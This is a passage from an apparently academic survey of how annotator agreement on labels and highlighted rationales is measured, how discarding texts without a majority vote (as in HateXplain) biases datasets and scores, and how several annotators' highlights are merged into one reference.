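Alpha rises from 0.34 to 0.56 as the number of words that neither annotator marked grows. With more of these words, two people are less likely to both mark "awful" by chance, and kappa approaches F1. The higher score is fair if the annotators considered all 94 unmarked words and rejected them, but inflated if those words are plot summary that nobody would think of marking.

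Researchers disagree about which measure of agreement to use. For *BAIT* (2026), Fettach and De Bie had two trained annotators search 50 news articles for nine ways wording can exploit readers' mental shortcuts, such as repeating a claim or citing an authority instead of evidence. Fettach and De Bie measured agreement on the marked passages with F1, arguing that when people choose passages freely, there is no fixed set of rejected passages from which to calculate chance agreement. Brandl and Eberle prefer kappa because F1 does not correct for chance agreement and has a higher baseline when people mark close to half of the words.

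Both arguments are sound, and which matters more depends on how much of the text people highlight. If two people each mark a share p of the words at random, their F1 will be about p. If they mark half of a short comment, that is 0.5, which could be mistaken for real agreement, but if they mark a tenth of an article, it is only 0.1. In the final version of *BAIT*, even the most common category covers at most about 13% of the words, so chance adds little to its F1 scores.

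Every agreement score depends on how much each person marks, so an annotator who marks fewer words can lower the score without contradicting anyone. In *HateBRXplain* (Salles, Vargas and Benevenuto, 2025), two people highlighted words in offensive Portuguese comments. One marked an average of 7.7 words per comment and the other 5.1. Highlights of those lengths cannot have an IoU above 0.67 or an F1 above 0.80, even if the shorter one falls entirely inside the longer one.

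The same thing happens with labels. One of Fettach and De Bie's annotators found "negativity bias" in 24 articles and the other in 11. Their kappa was 0.47, the highest value these counts allow, so all 11 articles were among the 24. The annotators agreed on the clearest cases, but one had a lower threshold for applying the label.

Kappa can also look too low when a category is rare. One annotator found the "bandwagon effect", an appeal to popularity, in three articles and the other found it in four. They agreed on 45 of the 50 articles (90%), but chance would produce 87% agreement, so kappa was only 0.23. The counts imply that both annotators found the effect in just one article and agreed on its absence in the other 44. Kappa therefore summarises people's ability to recognise the bandwagon effect better than the 90% figure does, although statisticians often treat such results as a paradox.

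### Spans and function words

Word-by-word agreement scores give "and" as much weight as "awful". Suppose one annotator drags from "awful" to "overlong" (001111) and another clicks on just those two words (001001). They may be marking the same evidence, but their masks have an IoU of 0.5 and a kappa of 0.4 because the first also includes "and" and "far".

Removing function words such as "and" and "the" before the comparison would help in this case, but it is risky as a general rule because lists of function words usually include "not", which can reverse the meaning of a highlight.

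Some researchers compare whole spans instead of words. The person who dragged has one four-word span and the person who clicked has two one-word spans, so their agreement is zero if only identical spans count. DeYoung and colleagues considered exact matching too harsh for scoring a model's highlights, so they count a span as a match if its IoU with a human span is greater than 0.5. Salles and colleagues used nearly the same rule to compare their two annotators, but also accepted an IoU of exactly 0.5. If one person marks "far overlong" and another marks "overlong", the IoU is exactly 0.5, so the spans match under Salles and colleagues' rule but not under DeYoung and colleagues'. One extra word matters much less in long spans. A nine-word span inside a ten-word span has an IoU of 0.9.

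James describes two measures that avoid such a sharp threshold. Gamma finds the best pairing of the annotators' spans, penalises differences in position and category, and corrects for chance. Boundary edit distance counts the changes needed to turn one annotator's division of the text into another's, and penalises near misses less heavily. Neither is among the measures that Herrewijnen and colleagues found in studies of rationales. Gamma takes a lot of computation, and the results of both measures depend on how much tolerance the researcher allows.

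### Averages over many texts

Researchers can measure agreement across a dataset by scoring each text and averaging the scores, or by pooling the words from all the texts and calculating a single score. Suppose A and B also highlight a long review, each marking 20 words, and five of those words are the same. Their IoU is 5/35, or 0.14, on that review and 0.67 on the short one, so the average is 0.40. Pooling gives 7 shared words out of 38 marked words, or 0.18. The pooled score is lower because pooling gives more weight to texts with many marks, whereas averaging gives every text the same weight.

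Pooling also changes the chance level for kappa. A text that neither annotator marks adds only agreement to a pooled kappa, like the 94 blank words in the earlier example. Kappa is undefined for that text alone, because p_e is 1 and the formula divides by zero, so a researcher who averages kappa over texts has to leave the text out or give it an arbitrary value.

Brandl and Eberle calculated kappa in two ways in one study. Three annotators read statements from Wikipedia and marked words that supported or contradicted claims about the climate. To compare the annotators with each other, Brandl and Eberle joined all the statements before calculating kappa, which averaged 0.36. The same marks had an F1 of 0.57 when averaged over supporting, contradicting and unmarked words. To compare a model with people, they calculated kappa for each item and then averaged, so the human kappa of 0.36 is not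 a ceiling for the model's scores.

### Comparing written reasons

Free-text rationales are harder to compare because annotators do not choose from a shared list of words. Researchers can measure how many words two explanations share. For this, Herrewijnen and colleagues list ROUGE, BLEU and METEOR, which were originally used to score automatic summaries and translations. Suppose annotator A writes "The script is clumsy" and annotator B writes "The dialogue sounds awkward". The comments mean much the same but share only "the", so their word-level F1 is 0.25. "The script is not clumsy" means the opposite of A's comment but scores 0.89 against it because they share four words.

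Semantic similarity measures such as BERTScore compare numerical representations of words, in which "clumsy" and "awkward" are close together. They handle synonyms much better than word-overlap measures do, but they can still give a high score to two sentences that differ only by "not". They are also useful for comparing highlights when two people mark different words that express the same idea. *MFTCXplain* reports BERTScore alongside IoU and F1 for this kind of comparison.

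Neither approach shows how much agreement to expect by chance. Explanations of film reviews all tend to mention films, scripts and actors, so even two unrelated ones will overlap somewhat. Researchers could estimate this chance overlap by comparing explanations of different reviews.

Another option is to ask annotators whether they accept each other's explanations, as VariErrNLI did with its sentence pairs. Two explanations can then both pass even if their wording is completely different. But people often accept reasons they would not have given themselves, so this does not measure whether annotators would explain a decision the same way.

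### Published scores for labels and highlights

Several datasets have figures for both labels and highlights:

| Dataset | Texts | Agreement on labels | Agreement on highlights | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | English social media posts | α 0.42 | α 0.49, IoU 0.35 | Muscato and colleagues |
| HateBRXplain | Portuguese comments about politicians | α 0.75 | α 0.62, IoU 0.67 | Muscato and colleagues |
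| HateBRXplain | The same comments | κ 0.75 | Span IoU 0.67, span F1 0.72 | Salles and colleagues |
| RaFoLa | News articles about forced labour | F1 0.81 | IoU 0.73 | Brandl and Eberle |
| BAIT | English news articles | κ 0.53 | F1 0.50 | Fettach and De Bie |

For HateXplain, the original paper reports an alpha of 0.46 for label agreement, while Muscato and colleagues report 0.42. The difference may arise because the original study excluded 919 posts on which all three annotators chose different labels, and excluding such posts raises alpha. *Learning to Explain* lists the 0.46 as agreement on highlights, so it compares a label score with its own highlight scores of 0.84 and 0.64.

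HateXplain's alpha is 0.49 for highlights and 0.42 for labels, but this doesn't necessarily mean that its annotators agreed more about reasons than about labels. The two scores cover different posts, because the label score also includes posts that most annotators considered normal, which have no highlights. The label score is also based on choices among three categories for a whole post, while the highlight score is based on yes-or-no choices for single words.

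In HateBRXplain, the order is reversed, but the two figures may come from different annotators. Salles and colleagues took the labels, and the kappa of 0.75, from an older dataset, HateBR, then had two annotators highlight spans in the offensive comments. Muscato and colleagues describe their IoU of 0.67 as a word-level score, yet it equals Salles and colleagues' span-level score to two decimals. This may be a coincidence, or the number may come from Salles and colleagues' paper.

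*BAIT* offers a cleaner comparison, because the same two people judged the same articles at both levels. Their agreement on whether an article contained a bias was highest for "hindsight bias", wording that makes an outcome seem predictable after the fact (kappa 0.63), but their agreement on which words expressed it was the lowest (F1 0.33). For "declinism", the claim that things used to be better, kappa was 0.56 and F1 was 0.66. Good agreement on a label evidently doesn't guarantee good agreement on the words behind it. This is even clearer in Sullivan and colleagues' study, where participants agreed almost perfectly on labels but had alphas of about 0.3 for highlights.

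The figures in the table can't be used to rank the datasets. RaFoLa's IoU of 0.73 would correspond to an F1 of about 0.84, and HateXplain's IoU of 0.35 to about 0.52, so the order of two rows can depend on which formula each paper used. The conversion is exact only for a single pair of highlights or for pooled scores. The datasets also differ in text length, how much people marked, and who did the marking.

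Agreement can depend heavily on who the annotators are. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) presents a dataset about arguments that leave a premise or conclusion unstated. Alpha for its labels ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 between batches, mainly because of which annotators worked on each batch. The task and guidelines stayed the same. Since batches of one dataset can differ this much, a gap of 0.1 or 0.2 between two datasets is weak evidence that one has harder texts or better instructions.

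Papers also differ in what they compare each annotator with. DeYoung and colleagues report kappas between 0.62 and 0.85 for highlights in six of the ERASER datasets. For three of these, including the film reviews, they compared each annotator with the majority vote on every word instead of with the other annotators. This raises the score because each person's marks help form the majority. In the six-word review, the majority vote is 101000, the same as A's mask. The three annotators have an average kappa of 0.64 with that vote but only 0.31 with one another.

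For the other three datasets, members of the research team highlighted a sample of texts and compared their marks with the existing ones. The highest figure, 0.85, comes from just 24 documents. Most ERASER datasets also use whole sentences as highlights, which prevents disagreement about where a phrase begins or ends.

### What counts as acceptable agreement

Researchers often describe their scores with words such as "moderate" or "substantial". These labels come from a 1977 article by the statisticians Landis and Koch, who called a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. They acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary.

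Other papers use different thresholds. *BengaliFig* (2025), a test of figurative language in Bengali, follows Krippendorff's guideline that reliable conclusions need an alpha of at least 0.80. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes values above 0.6 as generally acceptable and values above 0.8 as strong. HateBRXplain's 0.62 for highlights is therefore "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale, barely acceptable by the *Hitchhiker's Guide* and too low by Krippendorff's guideline. *Learning to Explain* calls 0.84 "substantial" and 0.64 "moderate", each one step lower than on Landis and Koch's scale.

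The original scales were designed for sorting separate cases into categories, and they suit highlights badly. In the worked examples, adding 94 blank words moved agreement between A and C from "fair" to "moderate", and comparing the three annotators with their majority instead of with one another moved agreement from "fair" to "substantial". No one marked a different word in either case. Agreement between two people with the same evidence in mind fell to 0.4 just because one dragged to select words and the other clicked. James cites Li and others (2024), who found that the conventions for categories do not carry over to tasks in which people label sequences of words.

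Comparing annotators' highlights with random ones is more informative than applying fixed cut-offs, because it accounts for short texts and long highlights. Salles and colleagues generated random marks with the same span lengths as their annotators' marks and found a span-level IoU of 0.49, compared with 0.67 for the annotators. If we rescale the annotators' score the way kappa rescales raw agreement, it is only about 37% of the way from random marking to a perfect match, so the agreement is weaker than 0.67 alone suggests.

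James also recommends confidence intervals, which show how much a score might change with another sample. James mentions that Wong and others (2021) propose judging agreement by repeating the annotation instead of using a universal threshold. Repetition suits highlights well because it tests whether a new group of annotators would mark the same words, which is usually what matters.

Even very high agreement shows only that annotators were consistent with each other. If the instructions told everyone to mark the first adjective in each review, agreement would be nearly perfect, but the highlights would be useless as explanations. Researchers who choose instructions only to maximize agreement may end up with highlights like these.

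### One annotator at different times

The scores so far compare different people, but the same person may also mark a text differently on another day. Researchers can measure this by giving annotators some texts twice. Brandl and Eberle's annotators worked through about 100 climate claims over several weeks, each claim paired with five statements from Wikipedia. The last batch repeated the three claims from the trial round, so Brandl and Eberle could calculate kappa between each annotator's earlier and later marks.

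Three claims with 15 statements are a small sample, so a few changed highlights could move the score a lot. The repeated claims also came from the trial round, when the annotators were new to the task. If they marked different words at the end, they may have learned the task in the meantime. Repeating claims from later batches would separate the effect of practice from ordinary inconsistency.

Such repeats are still worth having, because a score between two people is hard to interpret without them. Suppose A highlights the six-word review again a month later and this time marks "awful" and "overlong". A's kappa with the earlier marks is 0.25, the same as A's kappa with C. The difference between A and C could then be just the month-to-month variation in A's own choices. If A and C both reproduced their original marks, it would be much more likely that they see different reasons for the label.

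## Discarding texts without a majority label

Most classifiers learn from a single label per text, so researchers usually combine several annotators' labels by a vote. If no label wins, they often drop the text and everyone's answers to it. This is called item filtering, and it differs from screening workers, which removes all of one person's answers. A dropped text is left out of later steps, such as merging annotators' highlights and scoring a model's explanations against them.

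### The two selection steps in HateXplain

*HateXplain* collected posts from Twitter and Gab, a smaller social network, by searching for words on lists from earlier hate-speech studies. It left out posts with links, pictures or videos, because annotators might not see everything the post referred to. In a trial round, 621 crowd workers labelled 20 posts each, and 253 of them went on to the main task.

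1. Three workers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal.
2. If at least two of them chose the same label, it became the label of the post.
3. If all three chose different labels, the researchers recorded the post as "undecided" and excluded it from their analysis.
4. Two or three workers highlighted words in each post that the vote had made hateful or offensive.

| | Twitter | Gab | Total |
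|---|---|---|---|
| Posts collected | 9,055 | 11,093 | 20,148 |
| Undecided | 249 (2.7%) | 670 (6.0%) | 919 (4.6%) |
| Voted normal | 5,770 | 2,044 | 7,814 |
| Voted hateful or offensive | 3,036 (33.5%) | 8,379 (75.5%) | 11,415 (56.7%) |

A Gab post was more than twice as likely as a Twitter post to end up without a majority label. Few posts were discarded for this reason, so the mix of sources hardly changes. Gab supplies 55% of the collected posts and 54% of those with a majority label. Restricting highlights to hateful and offensive posts changes the mix much more, since Gab supplies 73% of those. A researcher who uses the highlights to test explanations is therefore testing mainly on Gab posts.

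Later studies repeat these choices. *Human Rationale Aggregation for Balancing Performance and Explainability in Text Classification*, an August 2026 workshop paper by Tsukamoto and Li, also leaves out the 919 posts. It divides the other 19,229 into 15,383 for training, 1,922 for validation and 1,924 for testing.

In the highlighting step, workers had to justify the label that had won the vote. The *HateXplain* researchers tried to return each post to the people who had labelled it but could not always do so, so some highlights come from people who had not labelled the post. The explanations in e-SNLI, a well-known dataset of sentence pairs, were also written after the labels and by different people, according to *In the Eye of the Beholder*.

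Even when the original workers did return, at least one of them had often voted against the label that the highlights support. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) found that of the 1,142 test posts with a majority label of hateful or offensive, 672 (59%) had a dissenting vote from at least one of the three labellers.

Muhumuza and colleagues looked at posts on which the workers were split between "hateful" and "offensive", and compared the highlights of pairs of workers. The average IoU was 0.586 for pairs who had chosen different labels and 0.568 for pairs who had chosen the same label, which is not a significant difference. They take this as a sign that the workers saw the same evidence but drew the line between offence and hatred in different places. That may be right, and overlap this high is evidence against careless clicking. But all the workers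 were supposed to highlight words in support of the winning label, whichever way they had voted, so the procedure itself would also tend to produce similar highlights.

### Disagreements that survive the vote

Dropping the undecided posts removes very little of the disagreement. Muhumuza and colleagues found that 48.7% of the training posts had a two-to-one vote. At that rate, about 9,400 of the remaining posts have a dissenting vote, ten times as many as the researchers dropped.

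A three-way split can only happen when all three labels seem possible to someone. If a post is clearly abusive and annotators disagree only about whether it is "hateful" or "offensive", three votes always produce a majority, so the post is never discarded. Of the 950 disputed posts in the test set, 405 (43%) were of this kind.

The number of labels also affects which posts get dropped. Each of the 919 undecided posts has one vote for "hateful", one for "offensive" and one for "normal". *HateXplain* merges the first two labels into "toxic" to test classifiers for bias against particular communities. All 919 posts would then have a two-to-one majority for "toxic".

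With two labels and an odd number of annotators, there is always a majority, so the filter removes nothing. For *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026), three native speakers of the relevant dialect labelled each of 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic as sexist or not sexist. Every comment has a majority label, but for 34.1% of them the vote was two to one. Someone with only the majority labels could not tell these comments from the unanimous ones.

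*SessionIntentBench* reduces its annotators' answers to two classes before counting votes. The share of two-to-one votes ranges from 28% to 66% across its four tasks, each with 14,000 questions. On the most disputed task, the three annotators were unanimous on 34.5% of the questions, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen between the two classes at random.

### How a filter shifts an average

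A filter changes a result when the texts it removes differ from the ones it keeps. The size of the change follows from a short calculation. Let f be any quantity that has a value for every text, such as its length or the IoU of its annotators' highlights, and let s be the chance that the text survives the filter. Texts with a high s count for more in what remains, so in a large dataset the average of f among the kept texts is:

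kept mean = E[f × s] / E[s]

Here E stands for the average over all the texts, so E[s] is the share of texts that the filter keeps. The covariance of f and s, which measures whether they rise and fall together, is defined as:

Cov(f, s) = E[f × s] − E[f] × E[s]

Dividing this by E[s] gives the difference between the two averages:

kept mean − full mean = Cov(f, s) / E[s]

If survival is unrelated to f, the covariance is zero and filtering doesn't change the average. If texts with a high f survive more often, the average goes up. The same covariance shifts the average more when the filter keeps fewer texts, because E[s] is in the denominator.

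Suppose half of the texts in a dataset are clear and half are ambiguous. Each annotator gives a clear text its most likely label with probability 0.90 and each of the other two labels with probability 0.05. For an ambiguous text, annotators choose each of the three labels with equal probability. Three annotators can give three different labels in six orders, so the chance of a three-way split is 6 × 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0135 for a clear text and 6 × (1/3)³ = 0.22 for an ambiguous one. Suppose also that f is 0.7 on clear texts and 0.3 on ambiguous ones.

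| Rule | Clear texts kept | Ambiguous texts kept | All texts kept | Ambiguous share of what remains | Mean of f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |
| At least two of three agree | 99% | 78% | 88% | 44% | 0.52 |
| All three agree | 73% | 11% | 42% | 13% | 0.65 |

Requiring two matching votes only reduces the share of ambiguous texts from 50% to 44%, and the labels of those that remain are close to random. A second panel that reached a majority on one of these texts would choose the same label only a third of the time.

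Requiring unanimity removes most of the ambiguous texts, but it also discards more than a quarter of the clear ones and raises the average of f from 0.50 to 0.65. This difference of 0.15 is the covariance, 0.062, divided by the share of texts kept, 0.42. The ambiguous texts that remain are no clearer than the ones removed, and were kept only because their three annotators happened to make the same random choice.

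We can estimate the shift for a classifier under HateXplain's actual filter by taking f to be the share of a post's annotators who chose the label the classifier predicts. This share is defined for every post, and on a three-way split it is exactly one third, whatever the classifier predicts. Accuracy would not work as f, because a post without a majority label has no correct answer.

Muhumuza and colleagues trained the language model BERT on the majority labels. Its accuracy was 80% on unanimous test posts and 58% on those decided by a two-to-one vote. It therefore matched an individual annotator between 60% and 67% of the time, depending on how often its wrong answers matched the dissenter's label. Putting back the posts without a majority label would lower that figure by 1.2 to 1.5 percentage points. Dropping them makes the classifier look slightly better than it is, but the remaining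 two-to-one votes affect its score far more.

### Stricter filters

Some studies select texts much more strictly. Chiang and Lee hand-picked clear items, and Jakobsen and others (2023) compared rationales on a subset of texts with full agreement on the label. Bazaid and Zubiaga mention a dataset of Algerian YouTube comments, by Guellil and others, that includes only the comments on which all three annotators agreed. The dataset also omits the individual annotations, so later researchers cannot study the disagreement.

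Keeping only the texts on which all annotators agree can change a dataset's class balance. By Muhumuza and colleagues' counts, this rule would remove 68% of the offensive posts in HateXplain's test set, 51% of the hateful ones and 36% of the normal ones. Offensive posts would fall from 28% of the set to 18%. The rule removes them most often because "offensive" is the middle category, so an annotator who disagrees can find the post either harmless or hateful. In the Arabic data, the same rule would lower the share of sexist comments from 42% to 37%.

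Votes can also decide between explanations. In *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019) trained two classifiers on the film reviews that Zaidan and colleagues had highlighted. One learned which sentences were important from the highlights, and the other from the labels alone. Crowd workers saw two copies of a review with its label, each highlighting the three sentences that one of the classifiers weighted most. They chose the copy whose highlights better supported the label, or answered that the two were equal.

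Strout and colleagues ignored workers who failed a test question and accepted an answer once two of the remaining workers had given it. Three workers were enough for more than 90% of the reviews. For the rest, a fourth worker broke the tie, since after a three-way split the fourth vote has to match one of the first three. The workers preferred the classifier trained on highlights for 43% of the reviews and the other classifier for 20%, and considered them equal for 36%.

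No review was discarded for lack of a majority, but the workers saw only the 166 of 200 test reviews that both classifiers had labelled correctly. When Strout and colleagues looked at reviews that both classifiers got wrong, the one trained on highlights tended to pick sentences that supported its mistake, while the other picked more sentences that supported the correct label. They had too few of these cases to draw a conclusion. The study's result applies only to correct predictions, although people may need explanations most when a prediction is wrong.

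### Agreement and test scores

The clearest evidence that agreement affects test scores comes from a study of offensive language, *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021). Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues collected 10,753 tweets about Covid-19, the US elections and Black Lives Matter, and had five crowd workers label each one as offensive or not. They trained a BERT classifier on tweets with five-to-zero and four-to-one votes, then tested it separately on tweets at each level of agreement.

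They also went back to OffensEval 2020, a competition in which most systems had scored an F1 above 0.90 on English tweets. They collected five new labels for 1,173 of its test tweets and rescored 81 of the submitted systems on them.

| Vote on the test tweets | F1 of their own classifier | Average F1 of 81 OffensEval systems |
|---|---|---|
| Five to zero | 0.860 | 0.915 |
| Four to one | 0.768 | 0.817 |
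| Three to two | 0.574 | 0.656 |

In the OffensEval sample, 76% of the tweets had a unanimous vote and only 10% had a three-to-two vote. Leonardelli and colleagues conclude that the high scores in the competition probably result largely from this mix. The mix could have arisen without any filtering by the organizers, since an estimated 69% of the 400,000 tweets that the study started from would get a unanimous vote and 12% a three-to-two vote. Because clear cases are common on Twitter, a classifier can have a high average score and still do poorly on the tweets that annotators disagree on.

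The same pattern appears in natural language inference, the sentence-pair task of *In the Eye of the Beholder*. For *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) took 3,113 sentence pairs from two standard test collections, SNLI and MNLI. Each pair's majority label had only three of five votes. They collected 100 new labels for each pair and published the results as ChaosNLI. The accuracy of the models they tested fell from about 0.9 on the pairs with the most agreement to about 0.5 on those with the least.

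Newer models have the same difficulty. Bazaid and Zubiaga tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and two smaller models trained on their Arabic comments. All three were wrong on 30% to 45% of the disputed comments and on 9% to 23% of the unanimous ones.

The models' weaknesses explain only part of the gap. On a two-to-one vote, the annotators match the majority only 67% of the time on average. BERT's 58% on HateXplain's disputed posts is 9 points below that, while its 80% on unanimous posts is 20 points below the annotators' 100%. By this standard, BERT has more room for improvement on the unanimous posts than on the disputed ones. The comparison favours the annotators, however, because their own votes make up the majority, and a fourth person would probably match it less often.

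Chance-corrected scores are even harder to interpret on texts chosen for their disagreement. In *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* (2026), agreement between people and models had a median alpha of 0.424 on data classed as confident, and was consistently negative on data classed as ambiguous. Selection alone can produce negative values. If every text in a set has a two-to-one vote between two labels, two of every three pairs of annotators disagree, whereas at most about half would disagree by chance, so the annotators' alpha with one another is also negative.

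Filtering can also change which model looks better. GPT-5.6 Terra and the smaller models had similar overall scores on the Arabic comments, but they made opposite mistakes. GPT-5.6 Terra labelled as sexist more than half of the comments that only one of the three annotators had found sexist, including religious advice about modest dress. The smaller models often missed comments that two annotators had found sexist. A test set of unanimous comments would hide most of this difference.

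A pattern can even appear only in the selected data. In *Selection Shapes the Boundary*, Choi (2026) studied words such as "no" that change which conclusions a sentence allows. "A dog barked" implies "An animal barked", but "No dog barked" does not imply "No animal barked". Choi had earlier found more disagreement about sentences with such words in ChaosNLI. The effect size was −0.284 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no difference and negative values mean less agreement.

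ChaosNLI includes only pairs with a three-to-two split or similarly weak majority, about 15% of the collections it draws on. Choi repeated the analysis on nearly 20,000 pairs without this selection and found tiny effects in the opposite direction, +0.032 for SNLI and +0.045 for MNLI. The original pattern had clearly disappeared, although only the signs and rough sizes of the effects are comparable because the two analyses measured disagreement on different scales.

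Choi also dropped only the pairs without a majority label, 155 from SNLI and 185 from MNLI. The effects changed to +0.030 and +0.044. This agrees with the formula, because removing 2% of the data changes an average little unless the removed items are very unusual.

### Reasons to filter

The best argument for filtering is that a weak majority often gives the wrong label. When Nie and colleagues collected their 100 labels per pair, the majority label changed for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. In one pair, the first sentence describes a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the second is "A woman is listening to music." Three of the original five annotators said the second sentence follows from the first, but 93 of the 100 new annotators said it might or might not be true.

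A test that uses such labels penalizes correct answers. *DatBench* (2026), which cleans up tests for models that answer questions about images, warns that flawed items hide real progress and reward models for fitting the errors. A judge model looked for wrong labels, ambiguous questions and unreadable images, and the filter removed 17% of one expert-written test and 24% of another.

*DatBench* starts from the items that every tested model answered incorrectly, so removing any of them can only raise those models' scores. If this removes 24% of a test, a model that scored 30% will score about 40% with the same answers. The new score may well be fairer, but it is not comparable with the old one.

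Filtering can also help with training. Leonardelli and colleagues trained classifiers on equal numbers of tweets from each level of agreement and tested them on a mixture.

| Training tweets | Number | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Five to zero | 900 | 0.746 |
| Three to two | 900 | 0.639 |
| Three to two, with random labels | 900 | 0.505 |
| Five to zero and four to one | 1,800 | 0.755 |
| All three levels | 2,700 | 0.745 |

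Training on the 900 unanimous tweets worked as well as training on all 2,700, and adding the three-to-two tweets to the others lowered the score slightly. The three-to-two labels still worked much better than random ones, but they gave no advantage even on three-to-two test tweets. There, the classifier trained on three-to-two tweets scored 0.567, and the one trained on the two levels with higher agreement scored 0.574. For a small training set, it seems sensible to choose tweets that people agree on. That is no reason to leave the others out of the test set, because a classifier in use will have to label them too.

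Researchers also filter to remove careless work, but a split vote is weak evidence of carelessness. Leonardelli and colleagues had already removed workers who did badly on test tweets, and 28% of their tweets still had a three-to-two vote. Among these, they found rhetorical questions, general outbursts of anger and references to earlier messages that the annotators could not see. In Bazaid and Zubiaga's study, the annotators were right on at least 95% of the hidden test comments and gave the same label again on 93% of repeated comments, yet they disagreed on a third of the dataset, apparently because they set different thresholds for what counts as sexist.

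If annotators' disagreements reflect differences between groups of people, filtering by agreement removes the texts on which those groups differ. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of annotation practice, argues that majority votes overwrite the judgements of marginalized groups. How far this applies to HateXplain is unknown, because the dataset does not record who its annotators were.

### Alternatives to dropping texts

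An undecided text can go to another annotator, as in Strout and colleagues' study. For HateXplain this would have taken 919 more labels on top of about 60,000, an increase of 1.5%. A fourth vote turns every three-way split into two votes against one and one, a very weak majority that the fourth person in effect decides alone. A larger panel gives a more stable answer. When Nie and colleagues had a second group of 100 people label a sample of the disputed pairs, its majority matched the first group's on 94% of the SNLI pairs and 86% of the MNLI pairs, but matched the original five-person label on only 78% and 66%. Few projects can afford 100 labels per text, though.

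Researchers can also keep the text and mark it as undecided. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) does this for 86 hateful tweets whose three annotators each gave a different answer about the target group. In 83 of them, one annotator had answered "none", which the guidelines did not allow for a hateful tweet. Most of these disagreements therefore came from a correctable misunderstanding of the instructions, which dropping the tweets would have hidden.

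If a project drops texts, readers need to know how many and why. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of whether AI agents recognize risks, gives a reason for each of the eight items it dropped from a sample of 251. Four came from scenarios without a clear user request, and the other four had more than one defensible label. The researchers then removed similar scenarios from the rest of the benchmark. Of the 243 remaining items, 165 had unanimous labels, 67 had majority labels and 11 were tied. The tied items stayed in the sample with final labels from a separate review, and the individual votes remained on record.

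*Split the Labor* (2026) tests a system that reads documents to find the reason for an outcome and can decline to answer. Only 162 of 1,000 labelled cases passed the paper's filter, and 33 of those were left for the evaluation. The filter had removed every case labelled "not determinable", the cases where declining is correct, so the paper says that its scores cannot show whether declining to answer is a benefit.

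Another option is to keep every text and replace the single label with a soft label, which records the share of annotators who chose each class. A two-to-one vote becomes 0.67 and 0.33, and a three-way split becomes a third for each class. Muscato and colleagues compared hard and soft versions of one training method on HateXplain. The soft version's predicted probabilities were closer to the annotators' votes, with a score of 0.702 compared with 0.644, and its accuracy on majority labels was almost the same, at 0.687 compared with 0.696. The soft version also used soft highlights, so the soft labels may not explain all of the improvement.

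Disputed texts remain hard to classify even with soft labels. In Muhumuza and colleagues' experiments, BERT's accuracy on disputed posts was 58% with or without soft labels. Bazaid and Zubiaga found that soft labels usually brought the smaller models' predictions closer to the annotators' votes on disputed comments but moved them further away on unanimous ones. A project that wants to flag doubtful comments for human review might accept the worse fit on unanimous comments, although none of the models reliably predicted which comments people would disagree about.

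Reporting results separately by level of agreement takes less work than any of these methods because it needs no new labels and no change in training, but datasets must include each annotator's vote. With those votes, a reader can split BERT's overall accuracy of 69% on HateXplain into its scores on unanimous and disputed posts, and work out how a stricter or looser filter would have changed the overall score.

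## Merging several people's highlights into one

A text that passes the filter has a single label but still two or more highlights. Researchers usually need a single reference to train a model on the highlights or score its explanations against them, so they merge the highlights word by word. The simplest rules only count how many annotators marked each word, while more elaborate ones give some annotators more weight than others.

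### Four rules applied to one review

Annotators A, B and C marked the review "Clumsy dialogue, awful and far overlong" as 101000, 111000 and 001001. "Awful" has three marks, "clumsy" has two, and "dialogue" and "overlong" have one each. Four common rules turn these counts into four different references:

| Rule | What it does | Words in the reference | Mask or weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | Keeps words that everyone marked | awful | 001000 |
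| Majority | Keeps words that more than half marked | clumsy, awful | 101000 |
| Union | Keeps words that anyone marked | clumsy, dialogue, awful, overlong | 111001 |
| Average | Weights each word by the share who marked it | the same four, weighted | 2/3, 1/3, 1, 0, 0, 1/3 |

The first three produce hard rationales, in which each word is either in or out. The average produces a soft one.

The best rule depends on the mistakes annotators tend to make. If they mark words that are not evidence, the intersection and the majority remove most of these. If they stop once they have marked enough to justify the label, their highlights omit evidence, and the union restores some of it. In the example, the union recovers "overlong", which only C marked, but it also includes "dialogue", which is not a criticism of the film. None of the three hard rules produces the exhaustive highlight of "clumsy", "awful"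 and "overlong".

The merged highlights also depend on the number of annotators. Suppose a third of all readers would mark a certain word. With three annotators, the word has a 70% chance of being in the union, 26% of being in the majority vote and 4% of being in the intersection. With nine, the chances are 97%, 14% and almost zero. Unions grow and intersections shrink as more people take part, so references made with different numbers of annotators are not comparable. The average avoids this problem because its expected value is a third for any number of annotators.

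On real posts, the union is much longer than any one person's highlight. Reichel (2022), in *Explainability in hate speech detection*, counted the marked words in *HateXplain*'s training posts. The first two highlights averaged 5.6 and 6.2 words, and the union averaged 9.2.

### Majorities that match no one

A word-by-word majority vote can produce an empty reference. Suppose three annotators each mark a different word in a review: "clumsy", "awful" and "overlong". Each word is a good reason for the label, but none has two marks, so the merged reference contains no words.

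When three annotators each highlight a different word, the majority mask is empty because majority voting picks the mask with the fewest word-by-word disagreements with the annotators. An empty mask differs from each highlight on one word, for a total of three disagreements. A mask with only "awful" matches one annotator perfectly but differs from each of the other two on two words, for a total of four. This count, like raw agreement, treats every word that both masks leave blank as a match. By IoU, the empty mask gets the lowest possible score, 0 with every annotator, while "awful" alone averages 1/3.

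Texts with an empty reference can then drop out without anyone deciding to discard them. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) train a classifier on both labels and highlights, but use only the labels for posts whose merged mask is empty. Reichel notes that the ERASER scoring program cannot handle texts with an empty reference. The posts lost this way are those whose annotators agreed least about which words to highlight, so the effect is similar to filtering texts by label agreement, but it depends on the highlights instead.

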